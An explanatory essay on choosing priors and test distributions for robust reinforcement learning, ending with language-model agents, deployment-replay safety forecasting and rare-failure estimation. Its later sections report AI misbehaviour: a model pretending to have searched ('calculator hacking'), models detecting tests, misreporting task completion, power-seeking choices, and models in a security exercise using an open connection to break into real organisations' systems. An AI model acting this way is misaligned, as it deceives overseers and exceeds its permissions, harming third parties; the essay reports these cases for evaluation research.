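Minimax-Bayes methods calculate the prior that would be worst for the designers instead of guessing one. Androulakis and Dimitrakakis explored the idea for sequential decisions in *Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret* (2014), and Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues developed it further in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They set up a game in which an imaginary opponent picks the prior, the agent picks a policy, and neither sees the other's choice.

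If the opponent simply minimises the expected return, it can pick an absurd prior, such as one under which every reward is zero. On the icy road it would pick 100% ice. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore let the opponent maximise the average regret. If ice has probability p, the fast policy's average regret is 505p and the slow policy's is 4(1 − p). The opponent chooses p to make the smaller of the two as large as possible, which happens where they are equal, at p = 0.79%. This worst-case prior is the break-even probability, where knowing the prior helps least in choosing a policy.

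| Policy | Regret on a dry road | Regret on an icy road |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0 | 505 |
| Slow | 4 | 0 |
| Fast on a random 0.79% of trips, otherwise slow | 3.97 | 3.97 |

The mixed policy in the last row is the agent's solution. Its average regret is 3.97 however often ice occurs, so an error in the prior cannot change it. Because the policy is cautious, it loses 3.97 points per trip even if there is never any ice. Randomising is barely better here than always driving slowly.

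A policy that is optimal for the worst-case prior is not necessarily robust. At the worst-case prior of 0.79% ice, the fast policy is also optimal, but it has a regret of 505 on ice. Kleine Buening and colleagues make the general point that several optimal policies tend to be equally good under the worst-case prior, and that the robust choice is a particular mixture of them.

The experiments used small problems. In a repeated choice between two actions with unknown success rates, the worst-case prior made the actions indistinguishable in advance. This prior was close to uniform but put slightly more probability on extreme success rates, and it changed with the number of actions and the weight on future rewards. With sets of 16 randomly generated environments, the minimax policy had much lower worst-case regret than the policy that was optimal for a uniform prior. In a harder test, with infinitely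 many possible environments of five states each, the minimax solution could be computed only approximately, but it was still the most robust of three policies across six different priors. There is no proof that the algorithm converges for problems of this general kind.

### Results for each parameter value

Testers can make their results useful to people with different priors by reporting returns separately for each parameter value. Changing the prior changes the weights in J, but not R(θ, π). If a report gives the fast policy's returns as 10 on dry roads and −500 on ice, a reader who expects 3% ice can calculate an average return of −5.3 without running another test. This calculation isn't possible from the reported average of 4.9 alone, because a policy that earned 4.9 in all conditions would have the same average.

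Jiang and colleagues provide a real example, because they report racing returns for different amounts of ice. Under the prior, SAMPLR and PLR with naive grounding have nearly equal returns, 616 and 618. Suppose a team expects half of its tracks to resemble those drawn from the prior and half to have ice on 40% of tiles. Weighting the two cases equally gives average returns of about 406 for SAMPLR and about 347 for naive grounding, so SAMPLR's longer training time might now be worthwhile.

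The precision of a reweighted estimate depends on how many tests there were at each value. If the results at different values are independent, the squared standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \sum_\theta p^*(\theta)^2\, \mathrm{SE}_\theta^2,$$

where $\mathrm{SE}_\theta$ is the standard error at θ. Suppose a car crashes on 5 of 20 icy test trips, which gives a crash rate on ice of 25% with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. At 1% ice this adds 0.1 points of uncertainty to the overall crash rate, and at 3% it adds 0.3. If the test set contains no icy trips, the reader has nothing to reweight.

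Reweighting is valid only for the policy the testers ran, because a policy retrained under a new prior has different returns. The categories also have to be fine enough. If "icy" covers both thin frost and black ice, and the reader's roads have more black ice than the test did, the reported average for ice will be too favourable.

### Conditions that no parameter represents

All these responses are limited to conditions that the simulator, the model or the data can represent. If the simulator has no setting for the sun, nobody can give low sun a probability, correct that probability or report a return for it. The opponent in minimax-Bayes learning can choose any prior over the listed environments but cannot add to the list. DRAGEN needs no list of parameters, but it only generates variations on its examples, such as new mugs from a collection of mugs. *DROPO* notes that users still have to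 choose which parameters to randomise.

Fitting the prior to real data can even hide the gap, because the fitted distribution may compensate for a missing effect by changing other parameters. For example, it may make the tyres slightly worse to account for an unmodelled slope. This helps where the log was recorded, but elsewhere worse tyres may not have the same effect as the slope. Fickinger and colleagues bound the resulting loss when no setting of the simulator matches reality. The bound includes a term proportional to H²Δ, where Δ is the largest mismatch between the real and fitted probabilities of the next state, over every state and action. Because Δ is a maximum, one state in which the simulator is completely wrong makes the bound useless, even if the car rarely gets there.

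Simchowitz and colleagues distinguish a wrong prior from a wrong model of how outcomes arise, and their theorem covers only the wrong prior. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) describes Thompson sampling's behaviour under a wrong model as still poorly understood, and begins its analysis with a choice between two actions. Designers may notice that their model omits a condition when no parameter setting reproduces a real log, but only if the condition occurred during recording.

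## From which distribution should the test set be drawn?

Testers who report returns separately for each parameter value still have to decide which values to run and how often. They can sample levels from the deployment distribution or from a wide range, design levels by hand, keep only the levels where the policy does worst, or search automatically for levels where it fails. The best choice depends on whether they want to predict average performance, rank several policies or find failures.

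### Five test sets for one road

Suppose 0.1% of real trips are icy. The table gives the average return that the fast and slow policies would get on five test sets, ignoring sampling error.

| Test set | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Trips sampled from the deployment distribution | 9.49 | 6.00 |
| Dry and icy roads in equal numbers | −245 | 5.5 |
| Twenty hand-designed roads, one of them icy | −15.5 | 5.95 |
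| The worst 1% of trips from the deployment distribution | −41 | 5.9 |
| The worst road that an adversary can find | −500 | 5 |

The first test set is the only one that predicts the average return in use and the only one on which the fast policy wins. The other four clearly show that something goes badly wrong, but none of their averages gives the crash rate.

The next table summarises what each kind of test set is good for.

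| Test distribution | Predicting average performance | Ranking policies | Finding failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment distribution | Unbiased | By expected return, with enough tests | Common ones only |
| Uniform or widened range | Only after reweighting | By average over that range | Any that are reasonably common in the range |
| Hand-designed levels | No | On the chosen situations | Those the designers thought to include |
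| Worst fraction of sampled levels | Gives a lower bound | By robustness within the sampled distribution | Only on levels that were drawn |
| Adversarially chosen levels | Only with importance weights | If every policy faces an equally thorough search | Best suited |

### Sampling from use or from a wide range

The plain average of a policy's returns over trips sampled from the deployment distribution is an unbiased estimate of its expected return. With enough trips, testers can use these averages to rank policies correctly by expected return. Before deployment, though, they can usually sample only from the prior.

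Many robustness tests use a wide range instead. *UACER* (2025), which proposes a method for training a policy against an adversary, is a typical case. Every five rounds of training, the experimenters switch the adversary off, step through a predefined range of values for parameters such as mass and friction, and report the average return over all settings. This guarantees the test includes unusual values. But the average gives every setting the same weight, so it predicts performance only for a world where all settings are equally common.

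The test range can also determine which policy ranks higher. In the icy-road example, the slow policy scores higher on any test set with more than 0.79% icy roads. A test that includes dry and icy roads equally will therefore rank it higher even if ice occurs once in a million trips. That may be the right choice for a cautious designer, but the designer should make it deliberately rather than let the spacing of a grid determine it.

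### The objection to hand-designed levels

Researchers in unsupervised environment design usually test their policies on hand-designed levels, such as the mazes of Dennis and colleagues. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) accept that these levels show how a policy does on tasks that matter to people, but argue that they are arbitrary, so success on them is not representative of general performance. They also argue that these levels do not test the field's main claim, that its methods produce policies that cope with the worst solvable levels.

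The fast policy's average depends heavily on the arbitrary choice of roads. It is −15.5 if one road in twenty is icy, but 10 if the person choosing the roads forgets about ice.

Hand-designed levels do have two advantages over random ones. A person can quickly draw a real maze, which random block placement rarely produces. Every research group can also run the same fixed set of levels, which makes results from different papers easier to compare.

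### Regret estimates do not identify the hard levels

A tester could find hard levels with the score that a regret-based teacher uses to choose training levels. But Rutherford and colleagues found that the usual scores are poor at identifying levels where a policy can still improve.

They examined two common estimates of regret. Both rely on the policy's value function, a network that predicts the return still to come. Positive value loss averages how far the outcomes exceed the predictions, counting only the positive surprises. Maximum Monte Carlo takes the highest return the policy has ever obtained on a level and subtracts the predicted return. The researchers compared both with a simpler measure called learnability,

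$$\text{learnability} = p(1-p),$$

where p is the policy's success rate on the level. It is zero if the policy always succeeds or always fails, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the policy succeeds half the time.

The comparison used JaxNav, a simulation in which a robot with a laser distance sensor has to reach a goal without hitting anything. The researchers collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 1, and scored each one. Maximum Monte Carlo did not correlate with learnability and correlated only slightly with success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that levels the policy had already mastered often got high scores. The researchers suggest this is because the robot sees little of its surroundings, so its value function predicts badly.

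This correlation analysis covers one trained policy in one environment, and the correlation with success rate is weaker than the paper's abstract implies. But a second check supports the practical conclusion. Across three training runs, the policy could already solve most of the levels that the regret-based methods had stored for replay.

Regret itself seems to be a sound target. A training method that used an exact measure of failure and sampled only solvable levels did about as well as Sampling For Learnability (SFL), the paper's own method, which trains on levels with high learnability. Without the restriction, the method did poorly because it favoured impossible levels.

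### Testing on a policy's own worst levels

For testing, Rutherford and colleagues measure difficulty directly by running the policy. Their protocol estimates the CVaR of its success rate in four steps:

1. Sample 10,000 random levels, all of them solvable.
2. Run the policy for 10 episodes on each level.
3. Select the α per cent of levels with the lowest success rates.
4. Run the policy again on those levels and report its average success rate in the new episodes.

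They repeat this for every training run of a method and for several values of α.

The new test separated methods that had looked about equal. In single-robot JaxNav, all the methods had similar success rates over the whole distribution, but SFL was clearly ahead on the worst levels over a wide range of α. The change was clearest in Minigrid, a set of grid mazes, where most methods did about equally well on the hand-designed mazes but SFL did significantly better than all the others on the worst sampled ones. The averages were close because every method solved the vast majority of the levels.

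The worst fraction of levels still depends on the distribution they are sampled from. When the researchers sampled mazes with at most 30 walls instead of 60, SFL's advantage in Minigrid disappeared, and some other methods did slightly better on the worst levels. In JaxNav, SFL stayed ahead even with fewer obstacles, because steering the robot is hard on any map.

*An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) used the same protocol to test NCC, in which an adversary gradually adjusts the probability of each level in a buffer. Three of the researchers also worked on the original protocol, so this is not an independent test of it. In Minigrid, where they could compute regret exactly, NCC with regret did far better on the worst levels than any other method, including SFL. The protocol therefore does not simply reward training on learnable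 levels.

In the other two environments, XLand-Minigrid and the survival game Craftax, the results on the worst levels roughly matched the ordinary test results. Monette and colleagues note that in Craftax, domain randomisation trains on the same distribution that the test uses. Testing on the worst fraction of that distribution shows a policy's weaknesses within it, but not how the policy copes with conditions outside it.

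A CVaR score gives some protection against errors in the frequencies. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes this protection to the worst-case reweighting described earlier. At α = 1%, average performance is at least the true CVaR under any deployment distribution that makes no level more than 100 times as likely as the test distribution does.

### Selection noise

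The protocol runs the worst levels a second time because a level can rank among the worst through bad luck. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) measured this effect in a simulation of 2,000 levels where the policy's true success rate was 0.5 on every level. The score on the worst quarter should therefore be 0.5, but ranking and scoring the levels on the same four episodes per level gave 0.19.

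The binomial distribution explains the number. By chance, the policy fails all four episodes on 1/16 of the levels and succeeds exactly once on another 4/16. The apparent worst quarter consists of all the levels with no success and three-quarters of those with one, so its average is

$$\frac{0.0625 \times 0 + 0.1875 \times 0.25}{0.25} = 0.1875.$$

The bad luck doesn't repeat when the policy runs again. Gilewicz and colleagues ranked the levels on one set of episodes, scored them on another, and got 0.49. They then swapped the two sets and averaged the results, so that every episode contributed to the score.

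Running more episodes per level reduces the error only slowly. With ten episodes, the same calculation gives 0.30 for the worst quarter and 0.09 for the worst 1%, so the second run in Rutherford and colleagues' protocol is still necessary.

Selection noise can also reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose policy A succeeds half the time on every level, while policy B always succeeds on 80% of levels and always fails on the rest. Their true scores on the worst quarter of levels are 0.5 for A and 0.2 for B. If testers use the same four episodes per level both to pick the worst quarter and to score it, A gets 0.19, while B still gets 0.2 because its result on a given level never varies.

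Scoring the worst levels on a second run still gives a biased result, because the ranking used to select them is noisy. Suppose the true success rate is 0.3 on a tenth of the levels and 0.7 on the rest. After four episodes per level, about half of the levels in the apparent worst tenth are ordinary ones. Scoring this group on the same episodes gives 0.17, which is below the correct value of 0.30, while scoring it on new episodes gives 0.50, which is above it. With ten episodes per level, the score on new episodes would fall to 0.40. Testers who care about a small, hard group of levels therefore need many episodes on each level as well as a second run.

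### What the worst fraction leaves out

A level can be among the worst only if it is in the sample. If one kind of level has a probability of 1 in 100,000, there is about a 90% chance that 10,000 draws include none. For a 95% chance of drawing at least one, testers would need about 300,000 levels, or three million episodes at ten per level. Even if the sample includes one, it may go unnoticed. At α = 1%, the score averages over the worst 100 of the 10,000 levels, so a single level where the policy always fails can lower it by at most one percentage point.

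Success rates also don't measure how bad a failure is. In JaxNav, a robot fails whether it stops short of the goal or drives into a wall, although only the collision incurs a penalty of 4 in the training reward. Rutherford and colleagues report success because it correlated strongly with return in their environments, but we can learn little from that correlation about rare, extremely severe failures. Testers can compute the CVaR of the return instead, as long as the reward reflects the severity of each outcome.

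Finally, the evaluator has to define "solvable". If impossible levels aren't filtered out, they may fill the worst fraction and give every policy the same score, as the blocked road did earlier. In a maze, a program can check whether a path to the goal exists. Checking this is harder with several robots. In the four-robot version of JaxNav, the researchers checked that each robot had a path of its own, so a level could pass even if two robots would meet head-on in a corridor too narrow for both.

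For walking robots, no simple program can tell whether a terrain is passable. Gilewicz and colleagues count a level as solvable if any of their trained policies succeeded on it at least once. They warn that this definition depends on which policies they compare. The definition also has a large effect on the scores. For one robot at full difficulty, the best method solved 4.4% of all the levels but 8.6% of the solvable ones.

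Removing the levels where every known policy fails is convenient for ranking training methods, but a company deciding whether to deploy a robot should want to know about those levels. For example, if no available policy can drive a car safely on some road, the right decision may be to keep the car off that road.

### Fourteen curricula on five robots

In their main experiment, Gilewicz and colleagues compare the rankings from several test distributions. They trained simulated four-legged robots with 14 different curricula, using five robot models and five training runs for each combination, or 350 runs in total. Eight parameters describe each terrain, including the slope, the height and width of stairs, and the width of gaps. A robot succeeds if it doesn't fall and ends far enough from where it started, about a metre for a robot of the reference size.

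The random test set contained 2,048 terrains from the training range, scaled down to a quarter of full difficulty. The held-out set contained seven kinds of structured terrain, such as stairs, trenches and waves, each at four strengths. On two of the robots, the same method had the highest average on both sets. The table shows the other three robots.

| Robot | Best on random levels | Its success on held-out terrain | Best on held-out terrain |
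|---|---|---|---|
| Go1 | ACCEL-LP, 64.0% | 40.4% | Terrain-CL, 45.8% |
| Go2 | Terrain-CL, 34.1% | 27.7% | ACCEL, 33.4% |
| Barkour vB | Terrain-CL, 60.1% | 42.8% | SFL, 45.2% |

Terrain-CL moves a robot to harder terrain when it succeeds and to easier terrain when it falls well short. ACCEL-LP is a version of ACCEL that favours levels where returns have recently improved. A designer who chose the method that did best on random levels would lose between 2.4 and 5.7 percentage points on held-out terrain. The loss on Barkour vB is within the noise, but the losses on the other two robots are statistically significant.

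Methods that score about the same on random levels can differ more on held-out ones. On Go1, Terrain-CL solved 62.3% of the random levels, and a method that trains only on easy random terrain solved 61.6%. On held-out terrain, they solved 45.8% and 38.6%, a difference of 7.2 points. On Barkour vB, Terrain-CL and ACCEL-LP were about level on random terrain but 12.7 points apart on the held-out set.

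The choice of test set affects whether learnability is a better training score than estimated regret. The benchmark used both scores with the same replay method, in a simplified version of SFL. On Barkour vB, estimated regret did slightly better on random levels (33.5% against 31.1%), while learnability did much better on held-out terrain (45.2% against 37.0%).

The held-out terrain differs from the random levels in difficulty as well as structure. Its trenches are between 5 and 20 centimetres wide for a robot of the reference size, while the gaps in training are at most 6 centimetres. The benchmark therefore does not show how much of the change in ranking comes from unfamiliar shapes and how much from greater difficulty.

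A harder test is not always better for comparing methods. On three of the five robots, no method solved more than 5% of the levels at full difficulty, which left little room to tell the methods apart. The researchers therefore used a quarter of that difficulty for their main results.

Testing on the worst quarter of the random levels added little here. On every robot except one, the leading group of methods was the same as for the average, or a subset of it. One robot trained with ordinary domain randomisation succeeded 84.5% of the time on all the levels and 84.6% on the apparent worst quarter, so its failures seem to have depended little on the level. Without the second run, selection noise would have made the worst quarter look much harder than the rest.

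All of these results come from simulation with one learning algorithm. On Go1 and Barkour vB, the policies were still improving when training ended, so longer training could change the order.

### Levels chosen by an adversary

After its sweep over masses and frictions, *UACER* also tests the finished policy against an adversary. The experimenters freeze the policy, train a new adversary against it, and measure the policy's performance under attack rather than its failure rate.

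An adversarial test can also make a policy look safer than it is. The worst return an adversary finds is never lower than the true worst case, so a weak search will make the policy seem robust. In the icy-road example, an adversary that only tries different bends and never changes the surface would give the fast policy a score of 10.

A policy may rank above another only because the adversary it was tested against was badly trained. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) recommends testing each policy against many varied adversaries trained with different settings, since settings that work well against one defence often fail against another. It scores a policy by its lowest return across the adversaries, or by its average return against the worst fraction of them (CVaR), with a smaller fraction for safety-critical uses.

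Here α means something different from what it means in the protocol of Rutherford and colleagues. A score over the worst 10% of adversaries measures performance against the strongest attacks the testers tried, not performance in the worst 10% of conditions in use, because the testers chose how many adversaries of each kind to include.

### Reporting several test sets separately

Since no single test set serves all three purposes, testers can use several and report each result separately. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises reporting worst-case and tail measures as well as the mean for safety-critical tasks. Gilewicz and colleagues recommend reporting any new curriculum's results on both random levels and held-out terrain.

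Averaging the results across test environments would hide which policy does best in each. Zeng and Dixit tested six policies for a four-legged robot in eight changed environments. The policy trained for the worst 5% of episodes did best with noisy speed measurements, delayed commands, rough ground and random pushes. In the first two, its average return was nearly twice that of an ordinary policy. But the policy trained for the worst 25% did best under changed friction, and the ordinary policy did best on slopes. If the researchers had averaged over all eight environments, the winner would have depended partly on how many of each kind they had included.

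An average can also hide a decline over time. *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues, 2024) describes three imaginary agents that all have an average return of 10 while conditions get steadily worse. One keeps the same return throughout, and another starts highest and ends lowest. For simulated tests, the paper proposes running an agent under normal conditions, changing the conditions at a known moment, and comparing the result with a run that uses the same random seeds but no change. In a deterministic simulator, the two runs are identical up to that moment, so any later difference is due to the change.

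Testers can also compare two policies level by level. Rutherford and colleagues and Gilewicz and colleagues run the methods on the same levels and count how often each one has the higher success rate. This complements CVaR, which scores each policy on its own worst levels and can therefore give the same score to two policies that fail on completely different levels. Small differences on single levels mean little, though. If two identical policies each succeed half the time on a level, their measured success rates over 40 episodes will differ by about 9 percentage points on average.

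Dividing a fixed number of episodes among several test sets makes each result less precise. With four equal sets, the standard error of each result is twice what it would be with one set. Each additional set also gives methods another chance to win by luck. The quadruped benchmark has 20 combinations of robot and level set, and comparing the best of 14 methods with the other 13 in each combination takes 260 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, at least about 13 would be significant even if all the methods were equally good, and the researchers did not correct for this.

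Reporting results separately may also leave no overall winner. In the benchmark, Terrain-CL was in the leading group in 13 of the 20 combinations and ACCEL in 11, but no method led in all 20. Counting combinations gives each one the same weight, which amounts to a uniform prior over test sets. A designer who has to choose one policy still needs to decide which results matter most, and should do so before seeing them, because afterwards it is easy to favour whichever test set the preferred policy happened to win.

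## Does the problem arise for language-model agents?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and carries them out by calling software tools, for example to search a database, run code or issue a refund. It has the same problem as the car on the icy road, because some conditions are hidden from the agent, some of them are rare, and a test set can misrepresent how often they occur. The problem is harder in one respect. Nobody can write down a credible prior over most of these conditions, so testers invent a distribution, extrapolate from a small sample or reuse records of past usage.

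### What takes the place of friction

For an agent, θ includes the wording of the request, the errors tools return, the presence of similar but wrong tools, the agent's permissions, and whether its machine can reach the internet. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes tool use as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that sees only part of its environment's state. The hidden part includes what the user wants, how each tool works internally, and whether the services behind the tools are running.

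A language-model agent can see the typos in a request, so oversampling typos in training should not change the best response to any request. Other conditions stay hidden until the agent acts. For example, when a tool refuses access, the cause may be a temporary fault, in which case the agent should try again, or a real limit on its permissions, in which case it should stop. If nearly all the refusals in training come from temporary faults, the agent will learn to keep trying.

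### Why nobody can write down the prior

Requests to a language-model agent are pieces of text, so they have no natural scale along which to spread probability evenly, as a single number like friction does. Engineers who disagree about the range of friction can settle the disagreement by measuring it. For requests, designers can list the kinds and give each equal weight, but the result depends on how they divide the list. If they split "typos" into "missing letters" and "swapped letters", typos get twice the weight of any other kind.

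The frequencies also depend on the agent. People give harder tasks to a more capable agent, and attackers change their requests when the old ones stop working, whereas a floor does not become more slippery when a robot improves. The formula for J assumed that p(θ) stays the same whichever policy the designers choose, which may not be true for language-model agents.

Some conditions are easier to estimate. A company can count in its server logs how often a tool times out. Network access usually depends on configuration, so the connection is open in every run of a test or in none. Doubt about it therefore resembles doubt about the uninspected bridge.

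Invented requests can differ greatly from real ones. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) compares simulated customers with the real users of a customer-service agent. The customer wrote at most 50 words in 89.0% of real conversations and 22.4% of simulated ones, and 200 words or more in 0.1% of real conversations and 14.9% of simulated ones. An unrealistic distribution can still be good enough for a rough ranking, since the simulation correctly identified the best and the worst of four versions of an agent, although it swapped the middle two.

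### Perturbed tools and requests

AgentRobustBench applies 22 kinds of perturbation to 199 tasks that require a single correct tool call, producing 3,522 altered tasks. Zhou and colleagues tested 21 models. They tied each kind of perturbation to a bug report from a real agent framework or to a published study, which shows that these conditions occur but not how often.

| What the perturbation changes | Examples | Typical loss of accuracy |
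|---|---|---|
| Text the agent reads | Typos, reworded requests or tool descriptions | Under 5 points |
| Available tools | A second tool with the same name, or a similar but wrong one | 10–20 points |
| Information for choosing a tool | Misleading names, costs or response times | About 40 points |
| Result of the first tool call | Time-out, refused access, garbled reply | About 30 points |

Larger models did not reliably lose fewer points. In LoopTool, a family of models trained for tool use, the version with 8 billion weights lost 43 points when tool information was misleading, and the version with 32 billion lost 51. All the models except OpenAI's o4-mini had 32 billion weights or fewer, so these results may not hold for the largest current systems.

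Zhou and colleagues then applied domain randomisation. They took an existing training recipe for a 3-billion-weight model and replaced its 4,000 clean examples with perturbed ones, drawn uniformly from 16 of the 22 kinds of perturbation and leaving out the six kinds of tool error. A second version kept about half of the clean examples.

| Model | Clean tasks | All perturbed tasks | Loss from misleading tool information | Loss from tool errors |
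|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, clean training | 63.8% | 40.4% | 45.0 | 31.5 |
| 3B, half perturbed | 65.8% | 46.1% | 36.4 | 23.2 |
| 3B, all perturbed | 64.3% | 46.3% | 33.1 | 23.1 |
| LoopTool-32B | 77.9% | 50.8% | 50.9 | 39.6 |
| MUA-RL-32B | 68.3% | 52.7% | 39.7 | 21.8 |
| o4-mini | 70.9% | 50.2% | 32.6 | 27.6 |

Perturbed training improved accuracy on altered tasks by about six points without measurably reducing it on clean ones. Accuracy also improved on tool errors, which were absent from training. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to persistence. After an error, the original model failed 808 of 1,194 tests, and in 380 of these it made no further call. The retrained model failed 702, and made no further call in about 240. But its wrong calls rose from 428 to about 462, which would matter if a wrong call moved money or deleted a file.

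The scoring also encourages persistence. One of the six errors is an access-denied error, and an agent that retries with the correct tool gets full credit, while one that stops gets none. This rule is appropriate when the fault is temporary, but not when the agent really lacks permission.

None of the perturbed scores predicts performance in use. Every test of tool errors contains an error, and the overall average depends on how many kinds the benchmark lists (five of the 22 are variants of a duplicated tool name). But readers can reweight the results, as with the icy road. In the last two columns, LoopTool-32B loses far more than MUA-RL-32B, another model trained for tool use, and the two are about level on perturbed tasks overall. If a share e of requests meets a tool error and the rest are clean, their accuracies are

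$$\text{LoopTool: } 0.779 - 0.396e, \qquad \text{MUA-RL: } 0.683 - 0.218e.$$

LoopTool is ahead unless more than 54% of requests meet an error. A company whose tools fail on 2% of calls should therefore prefer it, if tool errors are the only perturbation it expects. (With 199 clean tasks, each clean accuracy has a margin of about six points, so the exact break-even is uncertain.)

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

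A company may test a model on thousands of requests and then deploy it on billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict from the test requests how bad the worst requests in deployment will be.

A language model's answers vary, so the same query may produce a harmful answer once in a thousand attempts. Jones and colleagues call the probability of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. It shows how close a harmless result came to failure, much as a car's distance to an obstacle does.

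Let p be a query's elicitation probability, and define its score as ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives three possible shapes for the upper tail of such scores. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel distribution, whose tail is nearly a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

$$\ln P(\text{score} > \psi) \approx a\psi + b, \qquad a < 0.$$

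They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Now let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Setting the left side to ln(1/n) and solving gives

$$-\ln Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}, \qquad k = -1/a, \quad C = e^{b/a}.$$

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries thus multiplies −ln Q by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. Then −ln Q falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase, it reaches 6.1 at 10,000 queries and 4.1 at 100,000, or elicitation probabilities of 0.2% and 1.7%. A tester who sampled one answer to each of the original 1,000 queries would almost certainly have seen no failures.

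In the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous substances, asking for instructions on making it. To avoid sampling millions of answers, the researchers usually calculated the probability that the tested model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

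The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts missed by much more. Most of the probabilities were tiny, though, and the average absolute error was below 0.02. The method's forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores instead of only the tail.

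Two more experiments came closer to real use. One counted any answer containing a telltale keyword as a success, which required repeated sampling. The forecasts correctly predicted when the worst query would succeed more than half the time in 75% of cases. The other experiment varied the standing instructions a developer gives a model and forecast how often the model would choose a power-seeking or self-preserving option in multiple-choice questions, with an average error of 0.05.

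All of this assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. That was true in the experiments because the researchers split a single pool of queries into a small test set and a larger deployment set, at most a thousand times as large. They did not study distribution shift. The extrapolation estimates how much worse the worst case becomes as more queries of the same kind arrive. It does not cover new kinds of queries, and Jones and colleagues note that real attackers may adapt.

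The ten highest scores must also be representative of the tail. If one query in 50,000 uses a trick unlike anything in the 1,000 test queries, the fitted line contains no information about it. The predictor of Uesato and colleagues could similarly miss a new kind of failure.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) addresses the narrower problem of measuring the probability that a given query elicits a harmful answer. It samples answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and corrects the estimate with importance weights. This method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers, whereas 500 answers sampled from the original model would have a 95% chance of including no harmful ones. It does not estimate which queries people will send.

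### Tests built from past usage

Developers with a deployed product can use real queries instead of inventing them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI draws conversations at random from an existing model's recent traffic, removes the model's last response from each, and has the new model write a new one. An automated grader counts each kind of misbehaviour in these responses, and OpenAI uses the counts to forecast how often it will occur after release. Once the model is released, OpenAI runs the same grader on real traffic to check the forecast.

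The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the actual rates. Across releases, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. Where the rate of a behaviour changed by at least half from one model to the next, the method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, against 54% for a set of prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. (Both figures cover only categories for which that older set exists.)

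The method did no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. It did better only on behaviours whose rates changed, and there in 8 of 11 cases. It also made one very large error, on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the true rate was 35.2.

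Williams and colleagues traced such errors to two sources, the simulation and the change in conversations. To isolate the effect of the simulation, they had GPT-5.4 replay its own traffic and compared the results with its real behaviour. To isolate the effect of the change in conversations, they had it replay both old and new traffic and compared the two sets of results. The simulation caused most of the largest errors, and without its flaws the worst miss would have been a factor of about 2.5. In the terms used for robots, R(θ, π) contributed more to the errors than p(θ). But the releases were similar models in the same product, and the researchers caution against expecting the same after a large change in what a model can do.

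Unlike the car, a language model may recognise a test and behave differently. Replaying real conversations also reduces this problem. A detector built on GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of conventional evaluations.

For agents, a replay must also supply the results of tool calls, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI had another language model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by its employees. At first, a model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. After the imitator was given access to the original session, the code, past tool results and read-only network services, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

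The ChatGPT sample of past usage excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from the API and the coding agent, where agents do much of their work. It included only users who allow OpenAI to use their data, and it could not include uses that did not exist yet. Like any random sample, it can also miss rare events. OpenAI puts the practical limit at one case in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest that later versions could oversample risky conversations and correct for the oversampling, as the driving tests do.

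Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested the use of old records by replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, with recent OpenAI models. The estimated rates of misaligned behaviour were within a factor of about three of the real rates on average. For six behaviours connected with agentic work, such as misreporting which tasks were complete, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the other behaviours. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, so it contains few of the situations in which these failures arise.

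### Network access in two sets of tests

A sample of past conversations cannot reveal a mistake about the test environment itself. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed such a mistake. The company ran security exercises in a simulated network and told its models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left the connection open. In six runs, models used it to gain unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

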